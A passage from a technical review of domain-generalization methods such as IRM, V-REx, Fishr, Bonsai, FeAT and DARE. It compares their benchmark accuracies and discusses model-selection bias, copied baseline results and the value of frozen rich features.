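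Most of Fishr's gain over ERM comes from ColoredMNIST, which accounts for 11.0 of the 14.7 points it gains in total across the seven datasets. OfficeHome contributes another 1.8. Without ColoredMNIST, Fishr's average lead over ERM falls from 2.1 points to 0.6, and CORAL is only 0.1 behind Fishr. CORAL also matches or beats ERM on every real dataset except TerraIncognita, where it trails by 0.2 points. Matching label-dependent gradients therefore brought almost no advantage on real images over CORAL, whose penalty doesn't use the labels.

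IRM and V-REx gained about as much as Fishr on ColoredMNIST but scored far below ERM on DomainNet. Their DomainNet results also varied widely between repeated searches, with standard errors of 5.1 and 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM. On the other four real datasets, V-REx was close to ERM, averaging 70.6% against 70.9%. IRM was worse than ERM on all five real datasets.

ERM's 57.8% on ColoredMNIST is much higher than the 14% to 17% in the original experiments because DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn. Colour is misleading at test time only when the reversed environment is held out.

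### Results without test data

Ramé and colleagues limit their own claim of state-of-the-art results to the case where test data are available for model selection. A more recent comparison uses only the training environments. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report these accuracies for ResNet-50 networks on four of the real datasets:

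| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.6 | 58.2 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 38.7 | 43.8 | 47.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.6 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 41.7 |
| Average | 59.8 | 52.2 | 58.1 | 60.8 |

Fishr's lead over ERM is 1.0 point here and was 0.8 on the same four datasets in 2022, so it doesn't depend on choosing models with test data. Almost all of the lead comes from PACS and OfficeHome. The differences on TerraIncognita and DomainNet are smaller than Fishr's standard errors. OfficeHome is the only dataset with a gain of about two points in both tables. CORAL was ahead of ERM in 2022 but is behind it here, and IRM is 7.6 points lower on average.

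Changing the network helps more than adding the penalty. In the same study, ERM averages 61.9% with DeiT-S/16, a small pretrained vision transformer. This gain over ERM with ResNet-50 is about twice as large as Fishr's gain over ERM.

#### The effect of the selection rule

Do and colleagues tested POGM, their gradient-matching method, under both selection rules, so their results show the effect of the rule within one study. Across nine settings of POGM's main hyperparameters, accuracy on ColoredMNIST ranged from 60.3% to 65.2% with test data used for selection and from 50.4% to 51.7% without it. With one of these settings, selecting without test data lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 46.5% on TerraIncognita and from 87.8% to 85.8% on PACS. Both drops are larger than Fishr's lead over ERM on either dataset in the 2022 table.

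The figure of about 51% on ColoredMNIST is close to what plain ERM should achieve. When the reversed environment is held out, the best rule on the pooled training data uses colour and scores 10% at test. When either of the other two is held out, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour predicts the label correctly only 50% or 45% of the time on average. The best pooled rule then uses shape and scores 75%. The average across the three held-out environments is about 53%.

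Choosing a network by its accuracy on validation data from the training environments can reject one that the penalty trained successfully. In the two ordinary environments, colour is right on 85% of the images on average and shape on 75%. If one of the 20 networks uses only shape and another follows colour, the rule picks the one that follows colour. Holding out a whole training environment for validation doesn't help, because colour is still right on 80% or 90% of its images. The rule tends to choose the runs in which the penalty had the least effect, so some run may have found the invariant solution despite the low score.

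Selection with test data has the opposite bias. Suppose a method's test accuracy across its 20 settings is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 is then about 1.9 points above the method's average. A method with a standard deviation of half a point gains half as much. Fishr has three more hyperparameters than ERM, so it may gain more from this kind of selection.

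WILDS offers a compromise in datasets such as iWildCam, where the validation pictures come from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. This avoids using the test environment, but it can reveal a spurious feature only if that feature's relation to the label changes in the validation environment too.

#### Copied and repeated results

In the 2025 comparison by Do and colleagues, the results for ERM, V-REx and Fishr match those published by Ramé and colleagues in 2022 on every dataset, down to the standard errors. New training runs would not agree so exactly, so the 2025 table reuses the 2022 figures and adds no evidence on whether Fishr beats ERM.

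Copying can also introduce errors. In the same 2025 table, SAGM, a method that seeks flat regions of the loss, has exactly the same results on all five real datasets as a different method, CDANN, has in the 2022 table. Nguyen and colleagues report different figures for SAGM, such as 69.4% on OfficeHome instead of 65.3%, although they use a different selection rule.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their standard baselines as "reported or reproduced" but don't say which results were reported and which were reproduced. Fishr's one-point lead in their table may therefore come partly from older runs. But IRM's large deficit is hard to dismiss, because it appears on every real dataset under both selection rules.

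### Can invariance be too strong?

The penalties in the previous sections were too weak to remove a spurious feature. Nguyen and colleagues show that a penalty can also remove useful features. Their penalty makes the distribution of features within each class the same across environments. This differs from IRM's condition on the label, but it lets them directly measure how much information about the environment remains.

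They varied the penalty weight on one split of PACS, with three training environments. They also trained a second classifier to identify the environment from the features and the class. If the features are fully invariant within each class, this classifier can do no better than guess.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy at identifying the environment (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
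| 0.001 | 92.5 | 89.2 |
| 0.01 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| 1 | 75.5 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 16.1 |

On this split, the largest weight made the representation nearly invariant but useless for classification. The features predicted both the environment and the label little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time for the three environments and about 14% of the time for the seven classes. A little matching helped, and test accuracy was highest at a weight where the environment was still easy to identify.

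Nguyen and colleagues argue that requiring invariance across all environments can discard information that only some of them share. In their example, a feature X₁ equals the label in two environments and is noise in two others, while X₂ is noise in the first two and equals the label in the others. Each feature's distribution within a class changes between environments, so the penalty rules out both. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a fully invariant representation must lose at least one of the features.

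The conclusion needs qualifying, because the sum X₁ + X₂ can meet the invariance condition. If the noise, like the label, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the sum is the label plus noise in every environment, and it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. A model that chose the right feature for each pair would be correct every time, but only if it could tell which pair a new environment resembles.

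Their method, MESSI, tries to learn this. It passes an image through six small networks, called experts, and a router decides how much weight each expert gets. The penalty matches features mainly between the environments and classes that the router sends to the same expert. Nguyen and colleagues ran several variants on PACS with the same network and training budget, so these comparisons do not depend on copied results:

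| Variant | PACS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Experts without a matching penalty | 89.1 |
| Matching across all environments | 87.1 |
| Matching on randomly chosen pairs | 87.0 |
| Matching on pairs chosen by the router (MESSI) | 90.9 |

Matching everything lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and selective matching raised it by 1.8. MESSI also has terms that control the router and keep the experts different. When Nguyen and colleagues kept those terms and removed only the matching penalty, accuracy fell to 86.9%, lower than the experts without any of these terms. The full gain therefore depends on how the matching penalty and the other terms interact. The best version of MESSI takes 12 times as long to train as ERM on a ResNet-50.

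#### More environments, same amount of data

The theory for linear models suggests that more training environments make IRM more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues tested how adding environments affects CORAL, using a version of ColoredMNIST that also rotates the digits. They kept the total number of training images fixed and increased the number of environments from 3 to 17. In the test environment, colour was unrelated to the label.

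With a weight of 1 on the CORAL penalty, accuracy rose from 50.8% with 3 environments to 72.0% with 9, then fell to 69.4% with 17. With a weight of 500, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%, so the stronger penalty hurt accuracy more as the environments became more varied. The comparison has no ERM run, so some of the decline might have occurred without any penalty. The result shows that more varied environments can hurt a method that matches features, but it doesn't contradict the theory for IRM, because CORAL doesn't use labels.

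#### Choosing the kind of invariance

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, offer another explanation for why a fixed penalty can fail. They argue that the right kind of invariance depends on how the data arose, which the user usually doesn't know. They consider three conditions on the features Φ(X):

- The features have the same distribution in every environment among examples with the same label. This suits problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.
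- The label has the same distribution in every environment for a given value of the features. This is the stricter form of IRM's condition, and it suits problems where part of the input causes the label.
- The features have the same distribution in every environment, whatever the label. Behnam and Wang assign this condition to problems where a hidden factor affects both the label and part of the input.

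Enforcing the wrong invariance condition can remove the features that predict the label. SaCRL estimates how badly a representation violates each condition and shifts the penalty towards the condition that the representation can satisfy most easily while still predicting well. In the reported experiments, SaCRL outperformed methods that enforce a fixed kind of invariance on ColoredMNIST and achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome.

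However, the condition that is easiest to satisfy isn't always the right one. In the original ColoredMNIST, colour almost perfectly meets the third condition because red is equally common in every environment. Behnam and Wang's initial objective adds a penalty to the worst training risk if the chosen condition fails. Taken literally, this objective would select the third condition and a colour classifier, whose worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for a shape classifier. Their guarantees require environments varied enough to tell the three cases apart, which a user can't easily check.

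### Batch size and test environments

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) gives further reasons to distrust published comparisons of IRM methods. One is that earlier studies neglected the effect of batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Training with small batches worked better than several techniques designed for large batches. Results from large batches may therefore understate how well IRM can perform.

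This can't explain much of IRM's poor record on real images, because DomainBed experiments already use small batches. Ramé and colleagues, for example, give a batch size of 32 for PACS. This criticism applies more to the standard ColoredMNIST experiments, which process all the training images at every step.

The same work also warns that a single test environment can give a false impression of invariance, and recommends testing in several. ColoredMNIST shows why. Suppose a network follows the opposite of the colour on 20% of the images and shape on the rest. If the colours are swapped with probability q, its expected accuracy is

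0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × q = 0.6 + 0.2q.

In the usual test environment, where q = 0.9, this network scores 78%, better than the 75% of the invariant rule, which ignores colour. At q = 0.1 it scores only 62%. Testing at q = 0.9 alone would therefore miss the network's reliance on colour, while testing at several values of q would reveal it.

Better training might improve IRM, but some of the networks that succeed on ColoredMNIST may be less invariant than their test accuracy suggests. DomainBed only partly addresses this by rotating the held-out environment and averaging over three values of q. It trains a new network for each value, so it never tests one network across all three.

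### Do the benchmarks punish spurious features?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many popular benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing a spurious feature, because relying on that feature does not lower test accuracy. The spurious relation may weaken in the test environment, but a model that uses the feature still does better than one that ignores it.

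ColoredMNIST would be misspecified in this sense with a different test environment. Let a network follow colour on a fraction k of the images and shape on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.75 + 0.10k in the training environments, on average, and at test it is

0.75 + (0.25 − q)k.

When q is 0.2, colour is less reliable at test than in training, but accuracy still rises with k, the share of images on which the network follows colour. The colour rule scores 80% and the shape rule 75%, so ERM would beat a penalty that worked perfectly. Following colour lowers accuracy only when q is above 0.25. At q = 0.9, each 10-percentage-point increase in k lowers accuracy by 6.5 points.

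The formula also explains why "accuracy on the line" is a warning sign, as Salaudeen and colleagues propose. The term means that, across many models, higher accuracy in the training environments goes with higher accuracy at test. For networks that differ only in k, this happens when q is below 0.25 and reverses when q is above it. Salaudeen and colleagues show that a benchmark suited to measuring reliance on spurious features should not have a strong positive relation between the two accuracies, yet most leading benchmarks do.

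A positive relation between training and test accuracy is not conclusive for any single dataset, because models also differ in how well they recognise the invariant features, and recognising them better raises both accuracies. If the networks varied mostly in how well they recognised digits, training and test accuracy could rise together even at q = 0.9. To separate the two effects, one would have to compare models that recognise the invariant features about equally well but differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

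The objection weakens the case against the penalties but isn't evidence that they work. If spurious features improve accuracy on a real dataset, ERM's success there doesn't show that the penalties failed to remove them. But Fishr's small gains on such a dataset may not come from removing them either, and CORAL's nearly equal average in the 2022 table suggests another cause. IRM's losses still matter when new environments resemble those in the benchmark. On DomainNet, a representation that loses more than ten points of accuracy is a poor choice, even if it is more invariant. A user who expects a correlation to reverse needs to test on a dataset where one does, and ColoredMNIST is the only dataset in DomainBed that clearly qualifies.

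## What changes when the representation is frozen first?

If training can degrade even a correct representation, one remedy is to build the representation first, freeze it, and apply the penalty only to the head. Zhang and colleagues tried this with an algorithm they call Rich Feature Construction, or Bonsai. It collects many different predictive features, including spurious ones, without trying to make the representation invariant. Training the head then determines which features are used.

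### The Bonsai algorithm

The algorithm has a discovery phase, which trains several networks, and a synthesis phase, which combines them:

1. Train a network by ERM on the pooled training data, and stop when its performance on validation data gets worse.
2. Split the training examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from random weights. At each step, compute its average loss on each group and reduce the larger of the two.
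4. For a third round, split the data again according to the second network, add the two new groups to the old ones, and train a third network on the worst of the four.
5. Train one final network with a shared representation and a separate linear head for each earlier network. Each head learns to reproduce the predictions of its network, a procedure called distillation.
6. Discard these heads, keep the representation, and train a new head on the real labels, with or without a penalty.

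ColoredMNIST shows why step 3 finds new features. A first network that follows colour classifies 85% of the pooled training images correctly. The two groups are the images it got right and the images it got wrong, so a second network that also followed colour would have a 100% error rate on the latter. A network that followed shape would have a 25% error rate on both groups, and no rule based on shape and colour has a lower worst-group error. The second network therefore has to learn shape. Stopping early in step 1 matters because a network that had memorised the training data would leave no group of errors to learn from.

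The discovery phase does not use environment labels, so it cannot distinguish invariant features from spurious ones. Only a penalty on the new head compares environments.

Distillation helps because a user doesn't know in advance which round will find the invariant feature. Some other methods, such as PI, do something close to using the second network alone. PI scored 70.9% on ColoredMNIST but only 51.0% on the reversed version, where ordinary training finds shape first. V-REx on frozen Bonsai features scored 84.0% on that version. Features from different rounds can also be more useful together than apart. On Camelyon17, the networks from the first three rounds scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8%, while a head on the distilled features of the first two scored about 78%.

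The heads in step 5 are linear because flexible heads could extract useful features from the raw image themselves. The shared representation could then just pass on the image, and nothing would force it to contain useful features.

### ColoredMNIST: freezing needs a penalty

Zhang and colleagues compared four starting points for each method: random weights, ERM pretraining, Bonsai features that training could still change, and frozen Bonsai features. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. A network trained on images without colour scored 72.1%.

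| Method | Random | ERM | Bonsai | Frozen Bonsai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
| SD | 49.8 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

Freezing the Bonsai features raised accuracy for four of the six penalties and lowered it slightly for V-REx and Fishr. Compared with ERM pretraining, frozen Bonsai features improved V-REx and Fishr by less than a percentage point. The main benefit is that accuracy varies much less between methods, ranging from 68.4% to 70.4% on frozen Bonsai features and from 50.7% to 69.3% after ERM pretraining.

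All these figures again depend on settings chosen with test data. Zhang and colleagues argue that this favours the ERM start, where accuracy depends heavily on the number of pretraining epochs. It also makes the trainable Bonsai features look better, because the search could choose a stopping point before the features had drifted far. Those runs lasted at most 24 or 48 epochs, while runs on frozen features could last 480, or 3,000 for IRMv1. A user without test data to choose the stopping point might therefore gain more from freezing than the table suggests.

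In the last row, ERM on frozen Bonsai features scores 35.6%, about half of what the penalties achieve on the same features. The head can use both shape and colour, but ERM still gives most weight to colour. Freezing works on ColoredMNIST only when combined with a penalty on the head.

Freezing also makes it easier for the penalty to work. A head on this network's 390 features has far too few weights to memorise 50,000 images, so memorisation can't hide its use of colour. The earlier two-weight calculation for V-REx is too simple for a whole network, but it is a better guide to a head trained on frozen features. It predicts a weight of about 0.005 on colour at λ = 10,000. The head itself can still drift, however. SD's accuracy drifted during training on frozen features, though its best stopping point gave the highest score in the table.

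### Camelyon17: the features matter more than the penalty

On Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues used a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, and ran each method with five random seeds. They selected hyperparameters in two ways, using either held-out patches from the three training hospitals or patches from the validation hospital. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy when hyperparameters were selected using only the training hospitals.

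| Representation | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trainable | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 69.1 ± 8.1 | 71.7 ± 10.2 |
| Ordinary, frozen | not run | 69.6 ± 10.5 | 69.6 ± 10.5 | 69.6 ± 10.5 |
| Two-round Bonsai, trainable | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 71.6 ± 4.2 | 73.4 ± 3.3 | 74.0 ± 4.6 |
| Two-round Bonsai, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 77.9 ± 2.7 | 77.8 ± 2.2 |
| Three-round Bonsai, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7 ± 5.5 | 72.7 ± 5.4 | 72.8 ± 5.4 |

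ERM does as well as any penalty on the frozen two-round features, the opposite of the ColoredMNIST result. For ERM, starting from Bonsai features adds 6.2 points and freezing them adds another 5.4. But freezing an ordinary network's features brings no clear gain and leaves the variation between seeds as large as before. The improvement therefore comes from having richer features and keeping them fixed during later training. The gain of 11.6 points over plain ERM is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, but five runs are too few to measure it precisely.

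The penalties might have added little here because selection on the training hospitals tends to favour runs in which they have little effect. But they also added little when runs were selected with the validation hospital, with V-REx at 79.5% and ERM at 78.6%. Another possible reason is that the features Bonsai collected don't include one as attractive and misleading as colour is in ColoredMNIST.

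There may also be no fully invariant rule. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that if hospitals use different diagnostic criteria, the label depends on the hospital even after accounting for the pathology. In general, no representation, frozen or not, can then meet the invariance condition. Slavutsky and Blei instead give each training hospital its own random offset in the model and average over these offsets to predict at a new hospital.

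The third round shows that more features aren't always better. Its network was the least accurate of the three, and the final network had to fit the third network's features into a representation of the same size. Distillation quality also matters. When distillation used a stronger weight decay of 0.01, the distilled network matched the earlier networks' predictions on 93.9% of the training data instead of 99.7%. ERM on its frozen features then scored 75.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

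#### Different seeds or different data?

Bonsai trains several networks, so some of its gain could come from combining networks of any kind. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested a much simpler method. They trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and then concatenated the features or distilled them into one network. The table gives ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 with selection on the training hospitals.

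| Number of networks | Side by side (%) | Distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.3 | 66.9 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 69.9 |
| 20 | 76.5 | 73.2 |

Using twenty sets of features side by side recovers most of Bonsai's gain and reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 points, but makes the model 20 times as large. At equal size, Bonsai's method of training its second network clearly raises the score. Two ordinary networks distilled into one score 66.9%, about the same as a single network, while the two Bonsai networks score 78.2%. V-REx scored within two points of ERM on all of these combined features, which again suggests that the penalty adds little on this dataset once the features are rich.

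Zhang and Bottou explain that a single run does not collect all these features because a feature that adds nothing to training accuracy, given the features already present, tends to disappear during optimisation, even though it may be useful when the distribution changes. In separate experiments on learning new image classes from a few examples, combining five snapshots from a single training run worked about as well as combining five separate runs, so the single run had evidently found useful features and then lost them.

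Weight decay can speed up this loss of features. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, was more accurate on that task with weight decay. But a linear head on its frozen features scored 29.2% on the related 100-class task, compared with 49.7% when the network had trained without weight decay. This fits the extra gain from freezing on Camelyon17, since further ERM training can discard the features that Bonsai collected.

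#### Choosing hyperparameters

Model selection is difficult on Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.4 points in test accuracy over ten seeds with the same hyperparameters, so they ask for ten seeds in submissions to their leaderboard. *Accuracy on the Line* reports an even wider spread across different models, with test accuracies from about 50% to 95% among those that had 95% accuracy at the training hospitals. Validation data from the training hospitals are therefore little help in choosing a model for a new hospital.

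Zhang and colleagues found that, with ERM pretraining, test accuracy varied unpredictably as they changed the penalty weight. With frozen Bonsai features, it varied much more smoothly, and validation accuracy predicted test accuracy better. The choice of selection rule also mattered less. Selecting on the validation hospital instead of the training hospitals raised the accuracy of plain ERM by 3.6 points, but that of ERM on frozen Bonsai features by only 0.4.

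A likely reason is that most of the randomness in a training run affects which features the network learns. Once those features are frozen, training the head is a much smaller problem. For ERM with cross-entropy it is also convex, so different starting weights lead to the same minimum loss.

### Feature Augmented Training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on PAIR, accept the case for rich features in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, but criticise Bonsai as slow and unstable. Bonsai trains a whole new network in every round and combines the networks only at the end. During discovery, a user cannot check whether the final representation will keep the useful features or tell when another round will do harm.

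#### What a penalty can add

Chen and colleagues also offer a theory of why the starting features matter so much. They study a small convolutional network with two layers. Each input contains an invariant feature, a spurious feature and random noise, and each feature agrees with the label with a certain probability. They prove four results, mostly for a version of the network without non-linear activations:

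- ERM learns both features. If the spurious one predicts the label better on average, ERM learns it faster throughout training.
- IRMv1 with a large penalty weight, starting from small random weights, learns neither feature, however many training environments there are.
- If ERM has already learned both features well, the next IRMv1 update strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one.
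- If ERM has learned the spurious feature but hardly any of the invariant one, the next IRMv1 update weakens the invariant feature further.

On this account, a penalty can select among features the model has already learned but rarely creates new ones. Freezing the representation therefore does little harm if it is already rich, but any features it lacks can't be learned later.

The last of the four results may not apply at every stage of pretraining. In a cross-entropy model with the ColoredMNIST correlations and no weight on shape, the gradient of the IRMv1 penalty pushes the shape weight down when the colour weight is 0.5, but up when the colour weight is 1.73, the value that ERM would reach using colour alone. The result therefore seems to apply better to a network whose pretraining stopped early than to one that has fully learned colour. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their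 theory considers only how strongly each feature correlates with the label, although some features are harder for networks to learn than others.

#### The algorithm

Their alternative, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), keeps improving a single network. After each round it divides the training data, as Bonsai does, into examples the network gets right and wrong. In the next round it attaches a new head and minimises

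The objective is the new head's largest loss on any group of errors, plus λ times the sum of the old heads' losses on the examples they got right.

The first term makes the network learn new features, and the second makes it keep those it already has. The experiments use a lighter version that stores only the groups and the head from the latest round.

FeAT also has a stopping rule. On ColoredMNIST, Chen and colleagues reject a round if the sum of the network's training accuracy and its accuracy on the examples it is meant to retain is below 130%. The table shows this sum and the test accuracy after each round. In the reversed version of ColoredMNIST, shape matches the label on 90% of the training images and colour on 75% to 80%.

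| Dataset | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sum (%) | none | 160.0 | 128.8 | not run |
| | Test accuracy (%) | 11.1 | 70.6 | 10.1 | not run |
| Reversed | Sum (%) | none | 160.2 | 134.1 | 106.4 |
| | Test accuracy (%) | 73.5 | 17.3 | 85.4 | 12.5 |

Each round largely undoes the preference learned in the previous round, so the network alternates between colour and shape. The rule stops at the right point on both datasets, but the margin is narrow. With a threshold of 128%, it would have accepted the harmful third round on the original dataset, and with a threshold of 135%, it would have rejected the useful third round on the reversed dataset.

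#### A second test on ColoredMNIST

Chen and colleagues trained heads on frozen features from ERM, Bonsai and FeAT, which independently checks the Bonsai results. The table gives test accuracy on the original ColoredMNIST, with trainable ERM features for comparison.

| Method | ERM, trainable | ERM, frozen | Bonsai, frozen | FeAT, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 |
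| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 70.6 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 66.0 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Fishr | 69.4 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 70.6 |
| IGA | 51.2 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| CLOvE | 58.7 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.8 |

The main finding still holds on frozen features. With Bonsai features, ERM scores 11.2% and most penalties score about 70%, an even larger gap than in the original study. FeAT features are slightly better than Bonsai features for most methods but three points worse for IGA. Their advantage is larger on the reversed dataset, where IRMv1 scores 82.3% with FeAT and 76.7% with Bonsai.

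Freezing ordinary ERM features lowered accuracy for IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr. This supports the view that freezing helps only when the representation is good enough. It also suggests that a penalty can still improve a trainable representation somewhat. The comparison isn't quite even, because the trainable runs used several lengths of pretraining, while the frozen ERM features all came from 150 epochs.

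### Does Bonsai's gain carry over to other datasets?

The same study compares the three kinds of features on six WILDS datasets. The table shows the results of continuing with ERM, without an invariance penalty. The measure differs between datasets because it follows WILDS.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM start | Bonsai start | FeAT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumour patches) | Average accuracy | 74.3 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
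| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Worst-group accuracy | 55.5 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Worst-region accuracy | 33.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| iWildCam (animal photographs) | Macro F1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 10th-percentile accuracy | 51.1 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Average accuracy | 30.2 | 24.2 | 30.7 |

Chen and colleagues did not reproduce Bonsai's large gain on Camelyon17, and they found that Bonsai does worse than ordinary training on FMoW, Amazon and RxRx1. The Camelyon17 results conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues may have left the features trainable. They mention freezing for ColoredMNIST but not in their description of the WILDS experiments. If so, their results should be compared with those for trainable Bonsai features in the original study. With selection on the validation hospital, Zhang and colleagues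 found 74.7% for ERM and 76.4% for V-REx using trainable Bonsai features, while Chen and colleagues found 74.0% and 76.4%.

The baselines differ more. With the same selection rule, plain ERM scored 70.2% in the original study and 74.3% here, a gap that variation between seeds could easily produce. Part of Bonsai's original lead may therefore reflect an unlucky baseline. Zhang and colleagues also trained for longer, with ten epochs per discovery round, or about 95,000 steps at their batch size, and 20 epochs for the distilled network. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 steps per round and shortened the distillation because they found that longer training made the results worse. They also used smaller batches for Bonsai on iWildCam and RxRx1 because of memory limits. Neither study establishes how well frozen Bonsai features would do on Camelyon17 with ten seeds and a well-tuned baseline.

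FeAT avoids Bonsai's losses on Amazon and RxRx1, but its gains are modest outside Camelyon17 and CivilComments. Even on CivilComments, the 12.6-point gain shrinks to 1.8 points with group DRO, which trains on the worst group and scores 69.5% from an ERM start and 71.3% from a FeAT start. FeAT is much faster than Bonsai, though. On Camelyon17, FeAT took 101 minutes, compared with 215 for Bonsai and 56 for ordinary training.

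Another test by Chen and colleagues complicates the case for richer features. When they refitted only the last layer on a random part of the combined training and test data from Camelyon17, features from ERM, Bonsai and FeAT all scored about 95%. A user facing a new hospital would not have such data.

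## Does ordinary training learn features worth freezing?

On Camelyon17, frozen ERM features gave about 95% accuracy when the head was refitted on data that included the test hospital, but only about 70% when it was refitted on data from the training hospitals alone. One explanation is that ERM already learns the features that matter in a new environment and errs only in how the head weights them. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argue for this explanation on other datasets. If they are right, users need only a better head on frozen ERM features, not a penalty on the representation or richer features.

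Chen and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect this. If ERM learns both invariant and spurious features, a new head can give the invariant ones more weight.

### Refitting the head with test data

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on DomainBed datasets by comparing three ways of training a ResNet-50:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the training environments, as usual.
2. Freeze the features from the first network and fit a new linear head on data from all environments, including the test environment.
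3. Train the whole network on all environments, so that no distribution shift remains.

They call the second and third options "cheating" because domain generalisation rules out any use of the test environment, but they never train on the images used for scoring. The new head beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15%. It usually came close to the network trained on everything, though it fell about five points short in a few environments.

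Rosenfeld and colleagues checked whether a linear head with thousands of features to choose from would do well on almost any representation. They fitted the same kind of head to the network's features from before it had trained on the task, and these did not reliably give good accuracy. The useful features therefore came largely from ERM training on the other environments.

The experiment shows that the features contain the necessary information, but not that they are invariant or that a head could learn how to use them from the training environments alone. On ColoredMNIST, a representation that contained only colour would score 90% at test if the head learned from the test environment alone, because the head could reverse the colour rule. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted one head to all environments, so reversing the rule would increase its error on the training environments, but the head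 can still benefit from relations that hold only in the test environment.

### Domain-Adjusted Regression

Rosenfeld and colleagues also propose a way to find a better head without test data, called Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE). It assumes that environments differ mainly in how they shift, stretch and rotate a shared set of features, and it tries to undo these changes:

1. Train a network by ERM on the training environments and freeze its features x.
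2. For each environment e, compute the mean μₑ and the covariance matrix Σₑ of the features.
3. Multiply the features by Σₑ^(−1/2), which gives them unit variance and removes the correlations between them. This step is known as whitening.
4. Fit a single head β to the whitened features from all environments.

With k classes and the cross-entropy loss ℓ, the objective is

minimise Σₑ E[ℓ(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)x, y)] over β, subject to: softmax(βᵀΣₑ^(−1/2)μₑ) = 1/k for every class and every training environment.

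Suppose the label depends on a quantity z with variance 1, but a frozen feature records it as 2z at one hospital and 4z at another. The same feature value then corresponds to different values of z at the two hospitals, so IRM would have to discard the feature. DARE multiplies the feature by 0.5 at the first hospital and by 0.25 at the second, which recovers z at both. The correct factor for a new hospital is unknown, so DARE uses the average of the training factors, 0.375. If the new hospital records 3z, the adjusted feature is 1.125z, which is 12.5% too large but still useful.

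The average feature vector of a new environment is unknown during training, so DARE's constraint requires the head to give every class equal probability at the average of each training environment. The head must therefore ignore the directions in which these averages vary. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under their linear model of the features, the resulting classifier has the lowest possible worst-case error, provided that the new environment differs only by a limited amount in directions where the training averages did not vary.

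If there is also a fixed invariant subspace, DARE finds the best worst-case predictor once there are at least as many training environments as dimensions in which the averages vary. With fewer environments, it can still come close if most of the variation lies in a few directions. Its excess error then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of environments.

#### Removing spurious directions

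Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) take a related approach in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. Their method uses only the training environments to find spurious directions in a fixed set of features, then removes them. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, its guarantee, like earlier ones for invariant prediction, holds only when the number of environments reaches a threshold.

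The earlier example with two staining features shows why there is a threshold. A method that removes every direction in which the class means vary between the two training hospitals would still keep the sum of the two features, which fails at the third hospital. Freezing the features simplifies the search for spurious directions, but it doesn't reduce the number of environments needed to expose them.

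#### What DARE gains

DARE corrects changes in the features, not changes in their relation to the label. On ColoredMNIST, colour has the same mean and variance in every environment. With shape and colour as the features, the squared-error version of DARE gives shape a weight of about 0.29 and colour a weight of about 0.60. These are almost exactly the weights that ERM finds, so DARE's predictions would still follow colour.

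On real images, Rosenfeld and colleagues compared several ways of fitting a head to the same frozen ERM features, using only the training environments. The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over the held-out environments. Reweighted ERM adjusts each environment's weight for its size and has no invariance term.

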